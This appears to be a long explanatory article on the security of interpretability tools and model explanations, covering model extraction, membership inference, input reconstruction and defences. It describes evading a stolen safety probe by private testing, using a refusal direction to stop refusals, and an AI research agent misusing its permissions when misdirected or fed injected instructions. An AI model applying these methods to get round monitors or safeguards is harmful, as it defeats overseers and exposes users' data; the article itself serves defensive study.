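# Security of interpretability tools and model internals against theft and misuse

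## What interpretability tools read, and who would want them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it turns input into output. Its tools read the numbers the model computes along the way and assign meanings to some of them, and a few also change those numbers while the model runs. Most people who build these tools want safer systems, and they hope to learn why a model behaves as it does and to catch problems that its outputs would not show.

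The same tools that let a developer see inside its model also create a security problem, because other people may want the tools and the records they leave, and an attacker can get hold of both. The attacker might then build a copy of the model (model extraction), work out whether a given record was in its training data (membership inference), reconstruct what a user typed (inversion) or remove the safeguards. How realistic each attack is depends on what exactly the tools read, which is easiest to see by following one prompt through a model.

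### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network built as a stack of similar layers. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. The weights stay the same for every user and every question, while the model computes everything else anew for each input.

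In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave the unfinished phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" to a small 18-layer model at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The model completed the invented acronym with "DAG".

Before the first layer, software cuts the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A vector here is just a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion weights that comes up repeatedly below, the list has 3,584 entries. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer adds to it twice. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the position of the final "N" can draw on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms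 each position separately, and seems to do much of the recall of facts. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything written to it so far:

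$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

That makes the residual stream a common place to take measurements. Anyone who reads it at one layer gets the combined output of all the layers before it.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. They include the residual stream at every layer and the outputs of each attention layer and MLP. The server temporarily keeps some intermediate values for earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time the model produces a new token.

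After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each possible next token. The formula $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns the logits into probabilities. For the example phrase, the token for "DAG" gets the highest score. Most chat products show only the chosen text, though some programming interfaces also return scores for a few leading candidates.

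A gradient measures how much an output, such as the logit for "DAG", would change if an earlier number in the computation changed slightly. Computing it means working backwards through the layers, which requires the weights. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and interpretability researchers use them to find out which words or internal values the answer depended on.

Security researchers classify people by how much of a model they can access. Black-box access means seeing only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as logits or the activations of one layer. White-box access covers everything, including weights and gradients, and lets a person change the model as well as read it.

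### From raw numbers to tools

A person can't interpret a raw list of 3,584 numbers per token per layer. Interpretability tools turn some of this data into something readable, and they vary widely in how deeply they examine a model's internals.

The explanations that users see often only relate a model's inputs to its output. An explanation here is information returned with a prediction to show why the model made it, such as the importance of each input or a counterfactual like "the bank would have approved this loan at a slightly higher income". Some methods, including SHAP and LIME, vary the input and measure how the output changes. Others trace gradients from the output back to the input to find which pixels or words mattered. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods of this kind can give substantially different explanations for the same prediction.

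A probe goes inside. It is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request. A researcher collects examples with and without the property, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a formula such as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ a list of coefficients, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For Gemma 2 9B the whole tool is 3,585 numbers, which fit in a file of about 14 kilobytes.

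Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. Inspecting single neurons does not help much either, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get round both difficulties. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a very large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public set of such dictionaries from Google DeepMind, define it by

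$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f(x)$ the strengths of the features and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, while $\sigma$ now stands for a function that sets weak features to zero. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0,$$

the reconstruction error plus a charge for every feature in use. The smallest dictionaries in Gemma Scope have about 16,000 features and the largest about a million. A feature starts out as an anonymous direction. To label it, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have a language model describe what they share.

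A steering vector is simpler to make. The researcher writes pairs of texts, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the unwanted, subtracts the activations of the second from those of the first, and averages over the $k$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right).$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream during generation pushes the model towards the wanted behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a medical assistant that gives way whenever a patient objects to its advice. The pairs in this example contrast standing by an assessment with abandoning it to please the user. Subtracting the multiple of $v$ instead pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour.

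Circuit descriptions are meant to explain how a model produced a result. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's MLPs and whose features can write to any later layer. They then trace which features influenced which others on a single prompt. For the acronym "DAG", they found three main paths, one from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for saying the word's first letter to a feature for saying "DAG". The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so they prune it. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by a fifth.

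| Artefact | What it contains | What it is worth alone | What it is worth to someone who also holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for a user | Importances or a counterfactual for one prediction | Evidence about the model and possibly its training data, more so in large numbers | Little, since the holder can generate any number of them |
| Probe | A coefficient for each activation value, and a threshold | The name of the property, if the file gives it | A working detector, and a way to find inputs that escape it |
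| Sparse autoencoder with labels | Thousands to millions of directions, with descriptions | A readable list of topics | An index to the model's internals, without the cost of training one |
| Steering vector | One direction, a layer and a strength | Next to nothing | A ready change of behaviour, though one that is cheap to make again |
| Circuit description | A graph of features and their influence on each other | An account of how the model does one task | A short list of places to inspect or alter |
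| Stored activations | Vectors for every token of some body of text | Possibly the text itself | A better chance of recovering the text, and material for training new tools |

### Why most of the value depends on the weights

Probes, dictionaries and steering vectors do little without the model they were fitted to. A probe assigns a coefficient to each coordinate of the activation vector, so it works on a thief's model only if coordinate 1,207 means the same thing there as in the developer's model. Nothing in a transformer guarantees that. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual axes, and that one could rotate the whole space without changing the computation. If $R$ is such a rotation, the activations $h$ become $Rh$ and the right probe changes from $w$ to $Rw$. Applying the old $w$ to the new activations gives a meaningless score. Nothing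 makes two separately trained models use the same axes, so a direction that marks harmful requests in one is likely to be arbitrary in the other.

One hypothesis is that models trained on similar data may come to represent the world in similar ways. The survey finds some support for its weak form, in which different models arrive at similar algorithms, and less for the strong form, in which their internal representations converge. To move a probe from one model to another, a thief would need the strong form to hold or would have to fit a translation between the two representation spaces, which requires being able to run both models.

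A chat model starts as a base model that its developer then tunes, and tuning seems to leave most of the internal directions in place. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, made dictionaries for the chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 models by adjusting the dictionaries for the base versions. They cite earlier results at Google DeepMind in which most of a dictionary carried over. If a company builds its product on an open-weight model, a thief who steals its private probes but not its weights can download the parent model, and the probes will probably be of some use on it.

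Anyone who obtains a tool's labels can read them without a model. A set of probes with names like "weapons request" or "deception" shows what the developer watches for and, by omission, what it may not be watching for. Labels in a large feature dictionary are less revealing, because automated labelling describes every feature it can. For example, Google DeepMind's public demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 shows an entry for online scams and fraudulent emails, but that entry isn't evidence of anyone's priorities. A safety team's priorities are visible in its shortlist of the few hundred features, out of a million, that it picked for closer attention. This shortlist may be only a spreadsheet, and people can easily forget it when they list what needs protecting.

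### What the tools cost to make

Someone who steals a model's weights could save compute by also stealing the sparse autoencoders trained on it. Lieberum and colleagues contrast these with probes and steering vectors, which take little compute, whereas sparse autoencoders can take a great deal and be hard to train. The main release of Gemma Scope holds more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, for Gemma 2 models of three sizes. Counting variants with different levels of sparsity, there are over 2,000. Training them took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the effort at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. On the usual estimates for those models, both figures come to roughly $6\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations.

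The project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For a single site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes, or some 14 kilobytes per token. The same model's weights, at two bytes each, need about 18 gigabytes, so the full archive was around a million times larger. A thief with little time would take the weights because they are so much smaller. But the archive still has to be stored somewhere, and keeping it saves money. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them.

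*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the successor, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and over a trillion trained parameters. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from public collections of conversations and had the Gemma models answer them. A company tuning a dictionary to its own chat product might well prefer to use its own customers' conversations. The stored data would then include private text in numerical form, and an attacker may be able to recover the prompts from it.

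Cross-layer transcoders are harder again, because each layer needs a separate set of output weights for every layer after it. For a model with $L$ layers and vectors of length $d$, and with $e$ features for each entry of the vector, Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters as

$$N = \frac{e\,d^2}{2}\left(L^2+3L\right).$$

For Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the formula gives about 390 billion parameters with $e=32$, a value the survey uses for illustration. That is over forty times the size of the model itself. Doubling both the model's depth and width multiplies the parameter count by about fifteen. McDougall and colleagues used special software to reduce the computation, so that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square, but they still released full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion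 parameters.

The survey cites a figure from Ameisen and colleagues of about 3,844 hours to train a set for Gemma 2 9B on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, running at half its peak efficiency. Ameisen and colleagues describe their figures for open models as estimates, so this one is better read as a projection than as a measurement. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the training would cost under $12,000. On the same assumptions, the whole of Gemma Scope would take around 33,000 hours, or $100,000.

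A rival firm or a state could easily afford either sum, so saved compute is a weak motive for theft with a model of this size. The motive is stronger for the largest models, where the figure from the transcoder formula rises steeply and few organisations have the hardware to run the experiments at all. The figures leave out skilled labour, failed training runs, the labelled examples behind a good probe, and the knowledge of which layer to read and which features hold up under testing. These may matter more than compute at any model size. A thief who takes a finished set of tools gets the results of that work, though perhaps not the understanding behind it.

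### Tools in service

A probe that only takes measurements for research becomes more valuable to an attacker once it is deployed on a live system and can stop responses, because it is then part of the product's security.

Barez and colleagues describe several ways to monitor a model's internals while it runs. Linear probes can check whether a layer encodes malicious intent. Other monitors raise an alert when an unexpected dictionary feature becomes active, track how features influence each other, or compare activations with a record of normal behaviour. For monitoring during use, the survey recommends methods that scale, including probes. Probes scale well because scoring one token on Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,600 multiplications, compared with the billions the model performs for the same token. Simple probes have also done better than sparse autoencoders at detecting things for which researchers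 have labelled examples. Probes need the least computation of the tools in the table, so they are the most likely to be used as safeguards.

Once a probe is used as a guard, its coefficients and threshold describe that guard exactly. An attacker who also has the model's weights can test inputs against it privately, as often as they like, without sending the developer any suspicious requests. Even an attacker who has only the threshold and the name of the property learns something about where the guard is strict.

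Access to internals has also become a commercial service. The interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, which it described as the first hosted interface for mechanistic interpretability. Customers could work on the internals of open models such as Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's servers, using sparse dictionaries the company had trained. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and let safety researchers apply for access to them. This is the company's own account of its policy and doesn't measure harm. But Goodfire judged some features too sensitive for general sale even though a seller presumably wants to offer as many as it can. The underlying models were public, so anybody with the skill and hardware could still train a dictionary and find similar features.

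Such features can be used to change a model's behavior as well as to inspect it. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post about the release, recommends particular dictionaries for readers who want features for steering.

### Do the tools read enough to be worth stealing?

There is a reasonable case that interpretability tools do not accurately show how a model computes its outputs, and the best evidence for it comes from the people who build them. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of their 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The model was small, and the test was harder than average because it used prompts that the original answered correctly but without much confidence. To match the original's outputs exactly, they had to copy the attention patterns from the original run and correct the remaining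 error separately for each prompt. An exact match of outputs still does not prove that the two computations work in the same way.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a toy model whose true logic the researchers knew. The transcoders represented a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps. The resulting explanation matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model had produced it, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this error. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary.

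The survey adds that many features from sparse autoencoders may play no causal role, even when their labels seem sensible. Steering vectors often weaken on tasks slightly different from those used to make them, and plain prompting frequently controls a model better than methods that act on its internals. In one recent comparison, AI agents with tools that read activations predicted a model's behavior under changed conditions no better than agents with only transcripts. The argument is that a thief with a stolen copy will learn hardly more than a defender with full access, who learns little.

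This argument is convincing against the idea that a thief who steals the toolkit will thereby understand the model, but it is much weaker when the thief has a narrower aim. A defender who wants to rule out deception needs to know about every mechanism that could produce it, so incomplete knowledge is crippling. An attacker usually needs only one method that works. The survey cites the discovery of a single direction in the residual stream that can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, and adds that refusal may have other internal representations nobody has found. That is a serious gap in a safety case, but it may not matter at all to someone who only wants the refusals to stop.

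Some of the artefacts are valuable to an attacker even if the interpretation behind them is poor. A probe that blocks requests is worth evading whether or not it captures the model's real reasoning, and stored activations can expose a user's words even if no one assigns a feature to them. On present evidence, live monitors and activation archives are the most attractive items in the table to steal, and circuit descriptions are the least. Labelled dictionaries fall somewhere in between and become more valuable as the methods improve.

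### Who the attackers are

An ordinary user has black-box access, which means they see only the model's outputs and any explanations the product returns. They can ask many questions at low cost, and they may be curious, malicious or paid by someone else. They don't have access to the weights, so tools fitted to those weights are of little use to them, except for what the tools' labels and thresholds reveal.

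A rival firm may begin as an ordinary customer, but with a larger budget and its own researchers and chips. It wants to save development costs, so it values anything that helps it train an imitation, such as detailed scores or long records of the model's behaviour. It has little use for a dictionary for a model it does not possess.

States can try to steal the model's weights by breaking into networks or recruiting staff. A state that succeeds is in the position described in the table's last column, and each interpretability tool it also steals makes the model easier to study and alter. The research institute RAND grades a developer's security by how capable an attacker it should stop, with the most capable states at the top of the scale.

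Insiders often don't need to break in, because interpretability research ordinarily requires white-box access. The people who do it can read activations and run modified versions of the model as part of their job. Their work also involves heavy data traffic, since training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B without delays requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. At that rate, someone could copy a file the size of the model's weights in less than twenty seconds, and the transfer would be easy to miss among legitimate ones.

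The newest kind of attacker is an AI agent with credentials. Barez and colleagues describe agents that choose and apply interpretability tools without supervision. Such an agent might train a probe for a hidden bias, turn the probe into a steering vector, and test whether the model uses that direction. It needs much the same permissions as a human researcher. If its goals are wrong, or if an outsider feeds it instructions, it can misuse those permissions faster than a person could, and every step can look like routine research.

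## How explanations given to users reveal the model and its training data

Some products send back an explanation with each prediction, and it can reveal much of what is in the model's weights. Take a lender that scores applicants on three numbers with the formula

$$f(x) = 2a - 3b + c + 4.$$

A user who sees only scores needs four queries to find the three weights and the constant. Setting all the inputs to zero gives the constant, 4. Setting each input to 1 in turn, with the others at zero, gives 6, 1 and 5, and subtracting 4 from each gives the weights. If the lender also explains each score with its gradient with respect to the inputs, one query is enough. The gradient is $(2, -3, 1)$ for every applicant, and these are the weights. Subtracting the weighted inputs from the score then gives the constant. For an applicant with $a=b=c=1$, the weighted inputs sum to zero, so the constant equals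 the score, 4. For a model with a thousand inputs, a user would need 1,001 queries with scores alone, but still only one with an explanation.

Most models are not linear, but Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved a similar result for a small neural network with one hidden layer of $h$ units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0).$$

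Each hidden unit is off on one side of a flat boundary in input space and on on the other side. Between boundaries the network is linear, so its gradient is constant and equals the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the units that are on. If two nearby inputs have different gradients, a single unit has probably switched between them, and the difference is that unit's $w_iA_i$, up to sign. With high probability, order $h\log h$ gradient queries, where $h$ is the number of hidden units, recover a network that gives the same output for every input. The proof assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, so it doesn't cover networks whose hidden layer is wider than the input.

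An attacker who sees only scores needs roughly $d$ times as many queries as one who sees gradients, where $d$ is the number of input features, because a score is one number and a gradient is $d$ numbers. For example, a network with 100 hidden units that reads 784-pixel images has 78,500 weights. An attacker would need tens of thousands of scores to determine them, but only hundreds or a few thousand gradients.

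In an experiment with handwritten digits, a copy of a small network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Ten gradients for such images contain at least 7,840 numbers, so each request gives the attacker far more information, which counting requests alone will not reveal. For two larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold, at a lower target accuracy.

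### Five routes and one test

An attacker doesn't always get explanations by asking for them. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of 25 studies of such attacks, distinguish five routes:

- The service explains its prediction for an input that the attacker sent. Most of the studies assume this.
- The attacker works out an explanation without the service's help, from its predictions or from a substitute model.
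- An explanation made for someone else gets out through a breach, an interception or the person's own sharing.
- The attacker has privileged access to the model or its training data, as an insider might.
- The company publishes a simplified version of its whole model as an explanation, and anyone can study the copy.

Thirteen of the studies are about copying models, nine about membership inference and four about reconstructing records, with one study counted twice. Most of the targets were small classifiers for tables or images, such as logistic regressions, decision trees and small image networks. There is little work on language models, so none of the success rates below should be applied to a chat product. Someone copying a language model would mainly use its token scores and written reasoning.

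A high success rate doesn't show that the explanation was responsible for it, because the attacker might have done as well with predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage as

$$\Delta = M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q),$$

where $M$ measures the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the prediction output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ what the attacker already knows and $Q$ the number of queries allowed. Everything except the explanation has to stay the same.

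How much explanations leak beyond the scores depends heavily on the query budget $Q$. With one query, the lender's gradient reveals the whole formula, whereas without it the attacker learns only a single score. With four queries, the gradient adds nothing because the scores alone reveal the formula. In general, explanations leak the most additional information when queries are scarce or expensive.

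The digit experiment is hard to interpret by this standard because it compares gradients with labels. A service that already returns exact scores reveals more than labels would, so a gradient would add less there.

### Copying a model through its explanations

A copier needs inputs to send, and for some models these are hard to get. Medical records and a company's sales data are examples. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, studied an attacker who has no such data and trains a second network to invent inputs. The most useful ones are those on which the copy and the target disagree. To improve the invented inputs, the attacker has to know how the disagreement $L$ changes as the input $x$ changes. If $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ the copy and $l$ the measure of disagreement, the chain rule gives

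$$\nabla_x L=\nabla_x f\cdot\nabla_f\, l+\nabla_x\hat f\cdot\nabla_{\hat f}\, l.$$

The attacker can compute every term except $\nabla_x f$, the target model's gradient. Earlier attacks estimated this gradient by sending slightly altered inputs and comparing the outputs, but a service that offers gradient explanations returns it directly.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the copy reached 92.3% accuracy after 20 million queries, compared with 80.6% for an earlier method without explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report a more informative comparison from the 2024 version of the work: reaching 81.13% accuracy took 2.5 million queries with explanations and 20 million without. The two attacks used closely similar networks and training settings, so the difference roughly measures how much extra information the explanations leak. Miura and colleagues count six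 queries per round with explanations and seven with the older method. That explains little of the saving, so most of the benefit probably comes from exact gradients replacing noisy estimates.

These attacks still need millions of queries. At an assumed $1 per thousand predictions, the cost falls from $20,000 to $2,500. The researchers also restarted runs in which the copy was below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, and a real attacker would have to pay for those abandoned runs too. The method makes much more sense when nobody else can get the model's training data than when suitable inputs are easy to find.

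Few products show their customers raw gradients. A counterfactual is a more natural explanation for someone who has been refused something, but an attacker can also use it to roughly locate the decision boundary, which lies between the original input and the counterfactual, usually close to the counterfactual.

A single exact counterfactual can be enough to recover the lender's whole decision rule. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score of at least zero and shows applicants the decision and a counterfactual, but not the score. An applicant with $(a,b,c)=(1,3,1)$ scores $-2$ and is refused. The counterfactual is the nearest point on the boundary by straight-line distance, $(9/7,\,18/7,\,8/7)$. The step from the applicant to that point is $(2,-3,1)/7$, which gives the weight vector up to scale, and the constant follows because the point scores exactly zero. Practical systems return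 approximate counterfactuals and often change only a few features, so an attacker usually has to collect many and train a copy on them.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used counterfactuals to copy three small neural networks. One of them predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker knew how common each value of each feature was, but not how the features were correlated, and made up records from those frequencies to use as queries. After 1,000 queries with one counterfactual each, the copy agreed with the target on about 93% of test cases. A copy made by an attacker who knew nothing about the data agreed on about 85%. A copy trained without counterfactuals, on 8,059 real records labelled by the target, agreed on only 81%.

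That last comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The copy trained on labels predicted people's true incomes with 76.06% accuracy, almost exactly the share of people in the data who earned $50,000 or less, so it may have learned little beyond answering "low income" every time. Training settings also mattered. On a second dataset, of criminal offenders in Florida, the same kind of copy went from 71% to 85% agreement when the attacker tried other network designs. Counterfactuals also automatically give the attacker equal numbers of both outcomes, as Aïvodji and colleagues note. An attacker with only labels could balance the training set too, and this experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain. The 93% is therefore evidence that the attack works, but it doesn't measure how much more counterfactuals reveal than labels alone.

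Later attacks need fewer queries or produce exact copies. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) recovered decision trees and random forests exactly from a service that returned locally optimal counterfactuals, which is more than most companies would offer. Oksuz and colleagues also cite Yan and colleagues (2022), who copied image classifiers with and without attribution maps in otherwise identical attacks. The maps added up to 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10. These gains are far smaller than the savings reported for raw gradients.

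### What an attacker can work out alone

LIME and SHAP, the most common explanation methods for tabular data, give each feature an importance score. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday built Autolycus, an attack that uses these scores to decide which features to vary in the next query. It copied several simple classifiers with few queries, including a logistic regression trained on breast-cancer data, which took 100. But the evaluation tested the attack as a whole, so it didn't show how much the explanations contributed.

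In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested parts of the attack separately, using six datasets and five types of classifier. They first replaced the ranking of features by importance with a random choice. Knowing which features matter most gave the attacker no dependable advantage. Compared with a random choice, the SHAP ranking changed the agreement between copy and target by $-0.16$ percentage points on average (95% interval $-1.77$ to $+1.35$), and the LIME ranking changed it by $-0.64$. Individual results ranged from a gain of nearly 10 points for one decision tree to a loss of about 15 for a naive Bayes classifier, both on data about mushrooms.

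LIME also returns cut-off values. By default it divides each numeric feature into four ranges, so an explanation might show that rainfall between 65 and 95 millimetres counted in favour of rice. An attacker can then make the next queries at 65 and 95. Using these cut-offs from the explanations raised agreement by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points for a logistic regression on crop data.

The cut-offs, however, are quartiles of the background data that LIME uses, so they would be the same for any model. Magara and colleagues let the attacker calculate quartiles from a separate sample, and the attack worked as well as it did with the service's own values. On the crop data, a sample with one example of each crop was often sufficient. The service's values were clearly better, by 5.4 points on average, only when the attacker had examples of very few classes, such as 6 of the 17 crops.

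Autolycus therefore fails the test of marginal leakage in these settings, because an attacker with a little relevant data doesn't need the explanations. To show this, the researchers built their own attack, Cutpurse, which uses no explanations. On the crop data, Autolycus reached 80.4% agreement with the logistic regression, but only 39.5% when the cut-offs were withheld. Cutpurse reached 91.6%. It did worse than Autolycus on categorical data, where quartiles have no meaning, and it needs inputs from the right domain, a service that returns probabilities, and knowledge of what type of model to copy. The finding also doesn't cover gradients, which contain information about the model that no sample of data can supply.

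### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference can hurt the people whose records are in the training data, while model theft mainly hurts the company that owns the model. If a hospital trains a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, looked for a sign of membership in the spread of the numbers in an attribution vector. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the examples it learns from. A small change to a training record then rarely alters the prediction, and the entries of its gradient are close to zero. A new record is more likely to lie near a boundary, where the entries are larger and more uneven. For an attribution vector $\phi$ with average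 entry $\bar\phi$, the attacker calculates

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2$$

and guesses that a record was a member if the result is below some threshold. The vector $(0.1,-0.1,0)$ gives 0.02, and $(2,-3,1)$ gives 14. The lender's linear scorer is safe from this particular attack, since its gradient is the same for everyone.

Half of the records in each test came from the model's training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat that on two datasets, one of shopping histories with 600 yes-or-no features and one of Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It didn't work on photographs, where the spread varies too much from one picture to the next. It also failed on the census data and on a second hospital dataset, of diabetic patients. Attacks that used the model's predictions or errors failed on those two datasets as well. The models trained on them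 had barely memorised their training data. The census model was right 85% of the time on both its training records and new ones, whereas the Texas model was right 98% of the time on its training records and 52% on new ones.

It is doubtful that the explanation added much to the attack. Shokri and colleagues also gave the attacker the explanation together with the prediction or the model's error, and the combination did no better than the strongest single input. In one small experiment on the Texas data, the gradient worked better than the prediction, and they could not explain why. A gradient seems to add little to this attack when the service already returns full probabilities. It matters more when the service would otherwise return only a label.

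An attacker using attributions from LIME or SmoothGrad, which average over many altered versions of an input, did no better than chance. The LIME result comes from a much smaller experiment. The gradient attack also failed on the shopping data at that smaller size, so only the Texas result is informative about LIME.

Among the membership studies, the one by Liu and colleagues (2024) most clearly fails the marginal-leakage test. Their attack used attributions to choose which parts of an image to disturb, then tracked how the model's confidence fell. It ranked a random member above a random non-member about 92% of the time. But it also sent many more queries per record than older attacks, and a version that disturbed segments of the image without using explanations also greatly outperformed those attacks. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that both the explanations and the extra queries contributed.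 Ben Hmida and colleagues (2026) report up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier attacks, but those attacks also used explanations, so the comparison doesn't measure marginal leakage either.

Counterfactuals offer a different signal, the distance between a person's record and the nearest one with the opposite outcome. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) tested this signal on home-equity loans. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, they caught 5.13% of members, about five times the rate expected by chance. On other data and with other methods of generating counterfactuals, the results were often close to random. In a preprint by Ezzeddine and colleagues (2026), adding counterfactuals to an attack on a classifier of brain-wave recordings raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Counterfactuals do leak information, but the amount varies greatly between models.

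Some explanations show training records outright, such as those that list the past examples that most influenced a prediction. A record often strongly influences its own prediction, so a person who submits one may get the same record back, which proves it was in the training data. On datasets with many features, Shokri and colleagues recovered almost the entire training set this way. Unusual records have the most influence, which puts minorities at greater risk. A company can avoid this particular leak by never returning a real person's record as an explanation.

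Cohen and Giryes (2024) inferred whether a record was in the training data from how strongly it influenced the model's prediction for it, but this requires insider access to the model and its training. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2022) found that a simplified model published to explain a larger one can reveal more about which records were in the training data than the larger model does. Once the simplified model is published, its owner can't limit how often people query it.

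### Reconstructing the person behind an explanation

An explanation can expose the person it was written for even if their record was never in the training data. SHAP's importances are Shapley values, which divide up the difference between a person's score and the average score among the features. For a linear model with independent features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar x_i),$$

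where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ the person's value and $\bar x_i$ the average. Suppose the lender's applicants average $(5,2,10)$ and somebody's explanation is $(4,3,-2)$. Dividing by the weights $(2,-3,1)$ and adding the averages back gives $(7,1,8)$, the applicant's exact data. A customer who posts the explanation to complain about a decision, with the financial details blacked out, has published those details anyway.

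Toma and Kikuchi (2024) showed that this reconstruction is exact for linear regression with exact Shapley values. Commercial systems mostly use approximations and more complicated models. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tested services and tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their attacker first submits known records to learn how explanations relate to inputs, then uses this to infer the inputs behind somebody else's explanation. According to Oksuz and colleagues' account of the study, neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the features that mattered most to a prediction were the easiest to recover.

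Removing sensitive features from a model's inputs doesn't entirely stop explanations from revealing them. Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred race and sex from attributions even when the model had never received them, because other features acted as proxies. Their attack worked better with explanations alone than with predictions alone, and adding predictions didn't reliably improve it. This is stronger evidence that explanations leak private information than most of the membership inference results. Zhao and colleagues (2021) found a similar leak with images. A map of the pixels that mattered to a prediction also contains shapes from the original picture, so an attacker who had the map could reconstruct the picture better than from the prediction alone.

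In these cases the explanation itself is personal data and deserves the same protection as the record behind it.

### What each defence protects

A company may want to protect its model, the people in its training data or the people who use the product. Most defences help with only one or two of these.

| Defence | What it can protect | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and query monitoring | The model, against attacks that take many queries | Small budgets, multiple accounts, leaked explanations |
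| Coarser explanations | The model or its training data, depending on what the company removes | Attackers can fall back on predictions, and users lose detail |
| Noise in explanations | Membership and hidden attributes, in some tests | Light noise hardly hinders copying, and repeated answers average it out |
| Differentially private training | People in the training data | The model, and people who use the product |
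| Differentially private counterfactuals | The model, against copying through counterfactuals | Other kinds of explanation, including the attacker's own |
| Withholding explanations | The model and users' records, against attackers who depend on the service's explanations | Attackers who derive explanations themselves |
| Access rules and deletion for stored explanations | The person whom the explanation describes | Copies that the person chooses to share |

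When explanations reveal more, an attacker needs fewer queries, and the attack is harder for a monitor to notice. Rate limits would stop an attacker who has to send 2.5 million invented images, but they do much less against one who sends 1,000 requests for counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues note that their attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and spread them over several accounts, so that each account looks like an ordinary customer's.

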